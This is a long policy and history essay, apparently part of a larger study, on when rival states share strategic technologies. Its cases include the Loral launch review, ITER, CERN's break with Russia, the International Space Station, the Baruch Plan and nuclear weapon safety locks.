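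Satellites were easy to identify in the 1960s, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. In the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre close to one another and dock, so a craft that could repair a satellite could also disable one. Armies and businesses came to rely on satellites for many more purposes. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the "disclosure of information" through inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

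These talks had already stalled in June 1979, when the same two governments signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles. Other scholars blame the collapse of détente for the talks' failure, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came six months after the treaty. Comparing the two negotiations holds relations between the governments nearly constant and is more convincing than the overall count. Vaynman and Volpe rated both the technologies and how well each fitted the theory, and some of their ratings are generous. For example, they list no attempt to negotiate limits on motor vehicles, yet they count the absence of an agreement as strong support for the theory.

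### What carries over to joint development

A treaty inspector visits for a few days under agreed rules, while a partner's engineers may stay for years and need to understand what they see. Integration should therefore matter at least as much in joint development as in arms control. In the negotiations over the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. A clean interface similarly protects the secrets of partners who build together.

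In arms control, distinguishability helps states detect a banned weapon, whereas in joint development it helps them judge whether a partner has put shared civilian know-how to military use. A technology that is plainly a weapon is easier to limit by treaty, but that is no reason to expect two enemies to build it together. The theory is useful here only for projects with a civilian purpose.

Vaynman and Volpe classified rockets, nuclear technology and space technology but not fusion experiments or colliders. The table applies their criteria to all five.

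| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion experiments such as ITER | Mostly yes. The machine is huge, fixed in place and no use as a weapon. Laser fusion and tritium production are harder cases. | Little. Nobody sells fusion power, though the magnets and steels have other uses. |
| Colliders | Yes. They are large and fixed, and publishing the results makes secret uses harder to hide. | Little. The computers and detectors have wider uses. |
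| Space stations | No. Crews can repair or inspect satellites, and could also study ways to attack them. | Widely, if one counts all space technology. A station alone has few uses. |
| Long-range rockets | Yes for finished rockets since about 1970, but much less for the know-how. | Little. They launch satellites or warheads. |
| Uranium enrichment plants | No. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. | Little. They serve power stations and weapons. |

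Fusion experiments and colliders are in the easiest category, which fits the record of joint projects. The International Space Station fits less well, because its partners built it in a field where arms control had failed three times. Russia was hardly a rival in 1993, and that alone may explain the exception. It also helps that astronauts from several countries live on the station and can see much of what their partners do.

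Rockets show most clearly where the theory needs changing. A missile in a silo looks nothing like a space rocket on its pad, which helps someone counting missiles from orbit. That difference does not reassure a government that fears its partner will learn to build more reliable missiles, because engineers diagnose guidance faults in much the same way in both. Leakage depends most on whether the civilian and military versions share a path of development.

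A narrow leak can still be disastrous, as enrichment plants show. States have let international inspectors into these plants partly because a visit reveals little about their other forces. But developing enrichment technology jointly could give a partner the means to make a bomb. Integration measures how far a leak spreads but not how much harm it does, so the theory has to be combined with a judgment of the technology's strategic value.

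### American satellites on Chinese rockets

Under Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton, the US government gradually loosened its controls on commercial satellite exports to keep American companies competitive. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb, 2005) describes how responsibility for licences passed from the State Department, which put security first, to the Commerce Department, which also weighed trade. American companies began launching satellites on China's cheap Long March rockets. According to FlightGlobal, China lost three commercial satellites in nine launches between 1990 and early 1996.

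The last of the three was Intelsat 708, built by the American company Loral. On 15 February 1996 its rocket tipped over at lift-off and crashed near a village. Lamb writes that the explosion killed or injured more than a hundred people, while China at first admitted to six deaths. Chinese officials kept the American team away from the debris for about 12 hours, and Loral's engineers later found that the satellite's encryption devices were missing from the debris they had recovered. The explosion may have destroyed them, and at least one Loral employee thought the delay was meant to hide the casualties.

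The more serious leak came from the investigation. Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures and would not cover the next launch without an independent review. China's state launch company invited Wah Lim, a Loral vice-president, to chair the review, and he recruited engineers from Loral, its American competitor Hughes and European companies.

Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance platform, which tracks the rocket's orientation. The reviewers thought this did not explain all the flight data. They named two other places where the fault might be and recommended testing all three. On 10 May a Loral engineer faxed their report to China without a licence from the US government. A Defense Department analyst found out a few days later from an article in a trade newspaper.

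About ten days after the fax, the Chinese began testing a possible fault they had dismissed when they met the reviewers in Beijing. That fault, a failed amplifier in the circuit that drove one of the platform's frames, proved to be the cause. The Chinese announced 44 corrections before the same type of rocket flew again in 1997.

The timing is good evidence that the review helped China find the fault sooner, though Loral denied that any of the corrections resulted from it. It is much less certain that the review also improved Chinese missiles, and American agencies disagreed about this. The CIA found no significant missile technology in the report. A Defense Department agency concluded that the review would probably make both rockets and missiles more reliable. In 1998 a team from several agencies judged that China was unlikely to choose this guidance system for future long-range missiles.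 The team worried more that the Chinese had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure.

Both sides gained know-how, since the Chinese showed the reviewers design details of the guidance platform and let them tour the factories. Opponents of strict controls argued that Americans learned about Chinese capabilities and working methods through such contact.

### The Cox report and the laws that followed

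In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate these transfers and, later, alleged spying at American nuclear weapons laboratories. A declassified version of its report, *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China*, came out on 25 May 1999 and became known as the Cox report. The committee argued that China's rocket and missile designers worked so closely together that what one group learned would reach the other.

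Specialists in missiles, nuclear weapons and Chinese politics disputed much of the report. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) argued that the committee exaggerated how much American technology had sped up one of China's new missiles. They also accused it of misreading a Chinese policy on converting arms factories to civilian production as a plan for the whole economy. Their criticism weakens the claim about missiles more than the evidence that the launch review broke the law.

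Before the report became public, Congress classed all communications satellites as munitions in its defence authorisation act for 1999 and returned their licensing to the State Department. The department applied the rules to components and even to some basic research. The government also fined the satellite companies tens of millions of dollars. Supporters of the law argued that a space rocket and a missile use essentially the same technology, so helping with one meant helping with the other.

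Lamb concludes that the law did more harm than good. American manufacturers lost ground to foreign competitors that faced no such rules, and the Pentagon became more dependent on foreign suppliers for satellite parts. The industry was also hurt by other factors, including exchange rates and European governments' support for their own space companies. Lamb argues that the law passed partly because Clinton was in no position to oppose it during his impeachment, so Congress's reaction is an imperfect measure of how much the leak itself alarmed the American government.

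The Wolf Amendment of 2011 bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, and from hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA facilities. Congress has renewed it every year in its spending bills, according to Wikipedia's *Wolf Amendment*. Exceptions are possible with approval, but Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports that in practice the rule has stopped all talk of cooperation between the two space agencies. The *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*, a bill summarised by PolicyRisk, would cover NASA, the White House science office and the National Space Council, and allow only narrow exceptions that require certification and consultation with the FBI.

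At the debate that Payload covered, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute, a research organisation, defended the ban, arguing that China's armed forces are intertwined with its space programme, including work at leading universities. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, his point was that outsiders cannot tell the programme's civilian side from its military side. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied that other export rules already protect American technology and that the ban prevents even small projects that might improve relations.

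### Did exclusion make China self-reliant?

China finished its own space station, Tiangong, in late 2022. Critics of the American restrictions argue that exclusion pushed China to develop its own technology sooner, and that the United States lost its influence and ended up with a more capable competitor as a result.

The Wolf Amendment cannot have started China's space station programme, though it may have strengthened the case for paying for it. In 1992, 19 years before the amendment and before the disputed launch reviews, China's leaders approved a crewed space programme with a station as its eventual goal. China launched a small experimental station in September 2011, five months after the amendment became law, so engineers must have designed it earlier. The amendment also closed off the alternative of joining the International Space Station, which a Chinese vice-minister had described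 as China's hope in 2007.

American exclusion did not cut China off from foreign help. In the 1990s Russia sold it spacecraft technology and trained two of its astronauts. In the 2000s the European company Thales Alenia Space sold satellites built without controlled American parts, so Chinese rockets could launch them. The United States could withhold its own know-how but not its competitors', as Ding and Dafoe's idea of nationalisation would predict.

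Defenders of the restrictions can reply that a partner in a joint station might have built its own station anyway, with more American know-how in it. This can't be tested. The evidence that the restrictions hurt the United States is stronger in the satellite business, where American companies lost sales to foreign competitors, than in human spaceflight, where China had chosen to work independently before Congress shut it out.

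## What happens when a shared technology gains value or relations break down

Comparing a fusion reactor with a poison-gas programme has limits as a test of how strategic value affects sharing, because the two also differ in partners, cost and date. It is better to follow one partnership over time. The states and the machine stay the same while the technology becomes more valuable or the partners become more hostile, so any change in what they share is easier to explain.

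Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it an adversary of the West again. Over the same period, fusion began to look like an industry, while the strategic value of particle physics hardly changed. CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024, but Europe is still building a fusion reactor with Russia. Neither value nor hostility alone explains this, because Europe would have pulled back in fusion and kept working with Russia in particle physics if only value mattered, and would have dropped Russia from both if only hostility did.

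### Fusion becomes an industry

No fusion industry existed when ITER's members signed their treaty in 2006, but by the mid-2020s several of them were funding their own. According to industry database figures published in April 2025 by the Hong Kong news site Asia Times, total fusion investment up to 2024 was $5.63 billion in the United States and $2.49 billion in China. Investment in 2024 alone was nearly equal, at about $1.35 billion in the United States and $1.3 billion in China.

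A year later, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gave a much higher figure for China. He told a London conference that China had spent $6.5 billion on fusion infrastructure in about three years, and that other estimates ran to $13 billion, Asia Times reported in April 2026. He was urging Western governments to spend more, and his figure and the earlier one probably count different things. China's 9.1 percent share of ITER comes to about €2 billion if the total cost is €22 billion, as the project estimated in 2021, or $5.9 billion if it is $65 billion, as the US Department of Energy estimates. On Bajraktari's figure, China has therefore recently spent at least as much on fusion at home as it will spend on ITER in total.

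ITER has also fallen behind schedule. Its managers had planned to start burning deuterium and tritium in 2035, but in 2024 they moved the date to 2039. Duan Xuru, the chief fusion scientist of the China National Nuclear Corporation, said in March 2026 that China aims to complete its own engineering test reactor around 2035 and a commercial demonstration reactor by about 2045. Fusion schedules often slip, but if these dates hold, China's test reactor could be ready before ITER reaches full operation.

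Governments have responded by trying to control more of the industry. An adviser at the Department of Energy told Asia Times that the American fusion roadmap of October 2025 aims to build a domestic and allied supply chain and rely less on Chinese parts and services. Dan Jørgensen, the European energy commissioner, visited the reactor site in September 2026 and called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe", according to ITER's *European Commission visit*. He wants the European Union to be the first to commercialise it.

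Yet no member has left ITER. In April 2025, when Donald Trump imposed a 145 percent tariff on Chinese goods, the United States stayed in the project and China shipped large parts for the reactor's magnet system to France. The discounting example suggested that ITER's members would share less as a commercial reactor came closer. So far they have done this mainly by putting new money into national programmes, without withdrawing anything from the joint one.

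### A narrower science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their governments established diplomatic relations. It covers about 40 more specific agreements in fields from agriculture to nuclear fusion, and the two governments have repeatedly renewed it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as originally part of an American strategy to counter the Soviet Union.

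In 1991 China ranked seventh in research spending among the countries that report to the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. By 2021 it ranked second. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to the agreement's projects, which Chinese owners had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States. American critics could therefore argue that China's gain (W in Grieco's formula) had grown larger than the United States' gain (V).

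The US-China science and technology cooperation agreement was due to expire in August 2023. The two governments extended it twice for six months, let it lapse in August 2024 and signed a five-year renewal on 13 December. According to the State Department, the new version covers only basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). A 2022 US government list of such technologies included fusion energy, so joint fusion research may no longer qualify.

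The text came out the following April. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, points out that it also covers only work between the two governments. Earlier versions had encouraged cooperation among universities, in both the natural and social sciences. The United States asked for this change and two others, which protect visiting researchers from arbitrary detention and require each side to give the other comparable access to data. It is unclear how much the narrower scope matters in practice, because American officials had always thought the agreement bound only their own agencies. Chinese state media accept that the agreement covers less than before. CGTN's *Shifting tech landscape* lists public health, environmental science and disaster prevention among the fields that remain.

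The renewal involves the same two governments and almost the same document as the 2018 version, but the value of the technologies and the hostility between the governments had both risen since then. Hostility alone would have given Washington a reason to cut every field or drop the agreement, as some members of Congress wanted. The negotiators instead removed technologies with obvious commercial or military uses and kept basic science.

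Joint research papers help to separate the effect of rising strategic value from that of worsening relations. The Quincy Institute found that American papers with Chinese co-authors fell by nearly a fifth between 2017 and 2024, while those with European Union co-authors rose by 21 percent and those with Indian co-authors nearly doubled. American scientists were not withdrawing from foreign collaboration in general, which suggests that hostility towards China caused much of the decline. Some of the steepest falls in joint papers with China were in neural networks and wireless communication, where strategic value was high.

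### CERN and the war in Ukraine

CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. In December 2023 its council decided not to renew the cooperation agreement with Russia, and the agreement expired on 30 November 2024. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at the laboratory before the war, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

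CERN could afford to end its cooperation with Russia. Its partners have to replace the 2.3 million Swiss francs a year that Russia contributed to running the experiments and the 50 million francs' worth of equipment it was to provide for upgrades. The laboratory also had more than two years to prepare. Teams passed Russian colleagues' tasks to other institutes, and about 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States that let them keep working with CERN. CERN kept the hardware that Russia had already delivered, including detector parts.

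The CERN Council said it made the decision because one state's attack on another violated CERN's values, Science Business reported. Fear of losing an advantage does not explain the decision well. CERN publishes its results, so the gap between V and W was as small in 2024 as during the Cold War.

CERN had kept cooperating with Soviet physicists after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. One difference is that Czechoslovakia did not belong to CERN, whereas Ukraine is an associate member with its own delegation to the council. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with Moscow, supports the break and told Physics Today that the war in Ukraine, unlike the Cold War, is "a hot war".

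CERN cut other ties with Russia but kept its agreement with the Dubna institute. The institute has 16 member countries, but Russia provides nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its staff. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's experiments, points out that the institute works with at least 78 Russian organisations sanctioned for supporting the military.

A proposal to end CERN's agreement with Dubna failed in June 2024 because it needed a two-thirds majority and many countries abstained. Only Hungary clearly opposed ending it, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. The agreement remains, but CERN allows no new joint projects with Dubna and admits only scientists who were already involved. CERN's spokesman called the remaining relationship symbolic.

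### The space station after 2014 and 2022

The International Space Station has survived two breakdowns in relations. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. NASA had little choice, because the Space Shuttle had retired in 2011 and Russia's Soyuz was the only spacecraft that could carry American astronauts there until 2020, at a price that eventually reached about $90 million a seat. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister under American sanctions, mocked this dependence by suggesting that the United States send its astronauts up by trampoline. Russia also threatened to end its participation in the station after 2020, then agreed to stay until 2024.

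In February 2022 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked who would stop the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. Russian engines and cargo ships provided most of the thrust that kept it in orbit. But in July NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats on each other's spacecraft, so that both an American and a Russian would be aboard the station even if one side's vehicle could not fly. Russia announced the same month that it would leave after 2024, but in 2023 it committed to stay until 2028.

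In *From Russia With Love*, the economist Stephen Roach attributes the survival of the International Space Station partnership to a design that made the partners depend on each other for propulsion and power. He adds that crews and ground staff came to think of themselves as one team, and that the cost of breaking up was too high. Roach wants the United States and China to build the same interdependence into joint work on fusion, quantum computing and AI.

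ExoMars, a joint mission by Russia and the European Space Agency, lacked such interdependence. A Russian rocket and landing platform were to carry a European rover to Mars in 2022. The European agency suspended the mission that March and later ended the partnership. It now plans to launch the rover in 2028 with a European-built lander. The agency nevertheless remained Russia's partner in the space station. Ending the ExoMars partnership delayed a rover that was still on the ground, whereas breaking up the station would have put a crew and a working laboratory at risk.

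### Russian magnets for ITER

In November 2022, eight months into the war in Ukraine, Russia sent ITER a nine-metre-wide ring magnet, one of six that will shape the plasma and hold it in place (Euronews, *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France*, 2022). Russia also supplies ports for the reactor's vacuum vessel, equipment that protects the magnets' power supply, and gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with electromagnetic waves.

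The European Union has suspended Russia from its main research programmes. Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, a Romanian account of a Euronews investigation, reports that three members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 whether the Commission would also phase out its dependence on Russia in the ITER fusion project. Energy Commissioner Dan Jørgensen replied that ITER's founding rules allow a member to withdraw but do not allow the others to expel it. The article also reports that ITER signed a new agreement on research and training with Russia's Kurchatov Institute in June 2026, and that Russia's science minister visited the site in July. Cooperation at ITER has thus deepened in some ways during the war.

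Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian research organisation, rejects the legal explanation. She argues that ITER gives Russia access to technology with possible military uses, and that CERN's example shows political will matters more than legal rules (summarised in European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере*, 2026).

Rules alone do not settle whether a country stays in a shared project, since governments can break or renegotiate a treaty. But CERN's break with Russia is a weak precedent for removing Russia from ITER. Russia was never a member of CERN, which could buy or build what it lost for a fairly small sum. Russia bears about 9 percent of ITER's cost, and the other members would have to replace its specialised parts in a reactor already being assembled. Europe, which pays the most, would suffer most from further delay.

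### How dependence works in both directions

An example, again with invented figures, shows why dependence can keep old projects going and discourage new ones. Suppose a machine is worth 12 to each of two states and costs 10 to build. A state that builds it alone gains 2. If the two split the cost equally, each gains 7.

Now suppose one partner leaves halfway. The other has already paid 2.5. It must pay the remaining 5 by itself, plus 3 to redesign parts that only its partner knew how to make. Its total cost is 10.5 and its gain falls to 1.5, which is 5.5 less than if the partner had stayed. If p is the chance that the partner leaves, joining is better than building alone when:

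7 − 5.5p > 2

This holds as long as p is below about 91 percent. With so much money to save, even an unreliable partner is worth having.

Once the machine is half built, a state pays another 2.5 if it continues with its partner, or another 8 if it expels the partner and finishes alone. Breaking up therefore costs an extra 5.5, and a government will tolerate a good deal of hostility to avoid that. The money already spent is gone either way, so it should not affect the choice. The choice depends instead on the half-built machine, which the state can finish cheaply only with its partner. Roach calls this spending sunk costs. Governments may also dislike admitting that they wasted money, but the example does not depend on that motive.

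Suppose next that the technology is one the state cannot afford to lose, such as a system its armed forces need, and that the delay after a partner's departure would cost it a further 20. The condition becomes:

7 − 25.5p > 2

The state should now join only if its partner has less than about a 20 percent chance of leaving. A rival will often seem more likely to leave than that, so the state will build alone even though sharing would be much cheaper. If the state does join, its partner can demand concessions by threatening to leave.

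Governments have tried to escape this kind of dependence. The United States paid SpaceX to develop the Dragon spacecraft, which has carried astronauts to the station since 2020, and American cargo ships have since shown that they can raise its orbit. Congress also moved to phase out the Russian RD-180 engine for the same reason. In 2015 the head of the Russian space agency announced a plan to build a successor to the station with NASA, but the two sides never carried it out. Russia now plans its own station and agreed in 2021 to build a lunar research base with China, while NASA has paid American companies to design commercial stations.

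### Value or hostility

The table sets out the changes in each partnership since 2014.

| Partnership | Strategic value | Hostility | Cost of replacing the partner | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russian institutes | Little change | Sharp rise | Low | Ended in November 2024 |
| CERN and Dubna | Little change | Sharp rise | Low | Agreement kept, with no new projects |
| Space station, with Russia | Little change | Sharp rise | High, but falling since 2020 | Continues |
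| ExoMars, Europe and Russia | Little change | Sharp rise | Moderate | Ended in 2022 |
| ITER, with Russia | Rising | Sharp rise | High | Continues |
| ITER, United States and China | Rising | Gradual rise | High | Continues alongside rival national programmes |
| US–China science agreement | Rising in some fields | Gradual rise | Low | Renewed for government basic research only |

Hostility explains more of the breakdowns than rising value does. CERN and ExoMars cut their ties with Russia although their technologies had not become more valuable, and none of these partnerships ended because its technology gained value while relations stayed good. Value had a clearer effect on what two states stopped sharing once relations had deteriorated, as the science agreement shows. Grieco's formula roughly predicts this, because k is low between states that trust each other. It does not predict the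 break at CERN, where there was almost no gap in gains and members acted mainly to condemn an invasion.

How hard a partner is to replace is at least as good a guide to whether sharing will last as the technology's value or the state of relations. Apart from the reduced tie with Dubna, the projects that continued with Russia were those whose other members needed its equipment. But seven cases are too few to settle this, and ITER's ban on expulsion would protect Russia's membership even if its parts were easy to replace.

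These cases also include no partnership in which the technology's value rose sharply while relations stayed friendly. Europe and Japan are building separate breeding blankets, which suggests that commercial value alone can limit sharing. Europe's willingness to keep Russia in ITER may face a harder test if the research leads to a working source of energy. Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, a Swedish report on the project, notes that Russia's place in it would then matter much more.

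## What rivals shared when a technology frightened both

If rivals weigh a race against a joint project as the simple model suggests, fear will lead them to cooperate only when they believe the joint project is safer. The United States followed roughly that reasoning in 1946 when it officially proposed an international authority, including the Soviet Union, to own and develop the dangerous parts of atomic energy.

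### An international owner for atomic energy

By the spring of 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union, allies a year earlier, were quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring had alarmed the American public. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the US proposal for international control of atomic energy to scientists and officials who did not expect the country's monopoly on the bomb to last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

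In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who worked out the plan. They assumed that inspections alone would fail. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they worried partly that the people responsible for control would not know enough to recognise new threats.

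The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and bomb-material plants, run its own reactors, and do research on both peaceful and warlike uses. National governments could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority supplied in a form supposedly useless for bombs. (Zaidi and Dafoe note that this treatment of the fuel was not technically possible, though experts then believed it was.)

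Joint ownership would have made cheating easier to spot, because any national enrichment plant would have been illegal and inspectors wouldn't have had to work out what it was for. The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

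The balance would have taken years to build, and the United States would have kept its bombs until then. Under the plan, it would have handed over information, materials and factories in phases and given up the weapons last, with no date for ending production.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had made the terms harder for Moscow to accept. No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium resources, with no American disclosure in return.

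Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its atomic research and American ignorance of its uranium. He said Baruch was asking Moscow to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue negotiating.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Each government's plan required the other to give up its main advantage first. Better drafting could have narrowed the gap between the plans, but any sequence would have left one side exposed for a while, because only the United States had the bomb.

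The Soviet government also worried that foreign inspectors might find targets for an attack and weaken the regime's control at home. The Soviet physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn advised that an international authority would probably be American in practice, since the United States and its friends dominated the UN. The fear of attack was reasonable, because several American generals favoured a preventive war before the Soviet Union had the bomb. For a time so did the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought a later war would be far worse. The alarm that prompted the proposal for joint ownership also led some people to recommend striking first.

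In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the commission dissolved in 1952 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957 with much weaker powers. The agency inspects civilian nuclear sites but does not own the industry.

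### Why the fear was not enough in 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan. One was that the decision-makers were less frightened than the people who wrote the proposals. Most American officials did not look more than a decade ahead, and many were sure they could win any arms race in that time. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium for an early bomb. Officials also wanted the bomb to defend Western Europe, where the Soviet army was much larger.

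After Hiroshima, Stalin committed himself to building a Soviet bomb. Historians think he did not much fear its destructive power or an arms race, and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. By mid-1946 the Americans had lost hope of agreement too, and both sides kept negotiating mainly for propaganda.

In the racing model's terms, the leader thought it was almost certain to stay ahead and the follower thought it could catch up, so neither thought the race dangerous enough to give up its chance of winning. The Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence of how two badly frightened governments would act. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more fear would have removed every obstacle. Washington would have needed inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet programme, and Stalin saw that much access as a danger to his state. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single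 episode and that historians know less about the Soviet side.

Leaks were a further risk. In August 1945 the American government published a semi-technical account of how it built the bomb, partly to mark out what scientists could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and it helped the Soviet project. Moscow would have learned far more from an authority with a Soviet staff doing weapons research.

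### Locks simple enough to explain

By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, many of them at bases in Europe, and officials worried that an allied soldier, a thief or a panicking officer might set one off. To prevent this, they introduced Permissive Action Links. The first ones were partly mechanical locks that kept a weapon from arming until someone entered a code held higher up the chain of command.

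An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans as much as an unauthorised American one. So between 1961 and 1963, American officials and scientists explained the basic idea of the locks to their Soviet counterparts, despite the deep hostility between the two states and without asking for anything in return. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's senior lawyer, also described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

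Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, argues that such help has been uneven because safety technologies differ in complexity. A government can explain a simple device in a speech, a conversation or a sketch. The recipient needs the idea more than the skill, and the idea reveals little about the bomb.

Engineers built later locks deep into the warhead's electronics, limited the number of wrong codes anyone could try, and made the weapon disable itself if someone tampered with it. Copying these locks requires tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and can't fully write down. Engineers have to work side by side for a long time to pass it on, and they can hardly discuss how to protect a warhead's wiring without discussing the warhead. Ding argues that they will do this only if earlier technical cooperation has built enough trust for them to know what they can teach without giving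 away secrets.

### Measuring each other's bombs

American and Soviet weapons scientists began to build that trust in 1988, over a disputed treaty. In 1974 the two governments had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but neither had ratified the agreement. The Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. It distrusted estimates from distant seismometers because the strength of the tremors also depends on the rock. It preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and measure how fast the cable shortened as the shock wave crushed it, which shows how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets preferred seismology, which kept foreigners away from the bomb.

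In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country exploded a bomb at its own test site while the other's scientists took measurements, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. They used both methods and compared the results. Negotiators drew on this work to write new inspection rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The rules allowed the host to install devices that stopped the cables from picking up anything about the bomb's design, so each side could learn the explosion's yield and little else. The experiment is the clearest case in the nuclear record of joint development between rival states, although relations were warming fast.

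The scientists stayed in touch after the Soviet Union collapsed. In early 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads, visited their Russian counterparts in cities that had been closed to foreigners. The next year the laboratories ran joint physics experiments with Russian generators that use explosives to produce extremely strong magnetic fields. From 1994 they worked on protecting plutonium and enriched uranium with better fences, sensors and accounting, and the two governments signed an agreement to exchange warhead safety and security technology. American officials worried that unpaid guards would sell the material and that unpaid rocket engineers would go to Iran.

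The United States shared much less with China. Formal exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories began only in the mid-1990s. The laboratories held a joint demonstration of nuclear-material security near Beijing in 1998, but the exchanges then stopped amid the spying allegations that led to the Cox report. China had asked for help with nuclear locks earlier in the decade, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads.

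In 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since halted their official work on the subject, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both sides met at the centre in July 2026, but as private participants who could not commit their governments.

### How well complexity explains the record

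Ding compares four cases using archives and interviews. The United States shared basic safety technology with the Soviet Union in 1961–63 and complex technology with Russia in 1994–2007. It withheld complex technology from China in 1990–99 and from Pakistan in 1998–2003.

In these cases, Washington did not simply help friends and refuse enemies. It was on far better terms with Beijing in the mid-1990s than with Moscow during the Cuban crisis, but it helped Moscow and refused Beijing. Pakistan was a partner in the American war in Afghanistan from 2001, but received equipment for guarding weapons, not the advanced locks. Lack of interest from the recipient does not explain every case either, since China had asked for help. Fear of spreading nuclear weapons could explain the refusal to Pakistan, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power, but China had been a nuclear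 power since 1964.

The Russian case is harder to interpret because the United States barely regarded Russia as a rival when it shared complex technology. Friendlier relations may explain the sharing just as well as trust between engineers does. The comparison with China helps distinguish these explanations, because relations with Beijing in those years were not especially hostile and the most obvious difference was the history of technical contact. But that history was partly a result of politics, since it took a summit to get American scientists to a Soviet test site. Four cases are too few to fully separate the effects of politics and trust.

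RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from the case of the locks that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. It warns about passing on capability along with safety. In Ding's cases, a state transferred a simple lock to a clear rival, but none transferred a complex one.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced research into a shield against ballistic missiles, which became known as the Strategic Defense Initiative. He hoped it would free both the United States and the Soviet Union from the fear of nuclear attack. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and use the shield to stop any Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan tried to calm them by promising to share the technology, and he repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in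 October 1986.

Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea seriously. He said the United States would not share oil-drilling equipment, automatic machine tools or even dairy machinery, and that sharing a missile shield would amount to a second American revolution.

His argument was good. A government that restricts exports of ordinary industrial equipment to a rival is unlikely to give it the sensors, computers and interceptors of its most advanced weapons programme. Learning about the shield would also have made it easier for the Soviets to design missiles to defeat it. Reagan seems to have been sincere, but he would have left office before there was anything to share, and no later president would have had to keep his promise.

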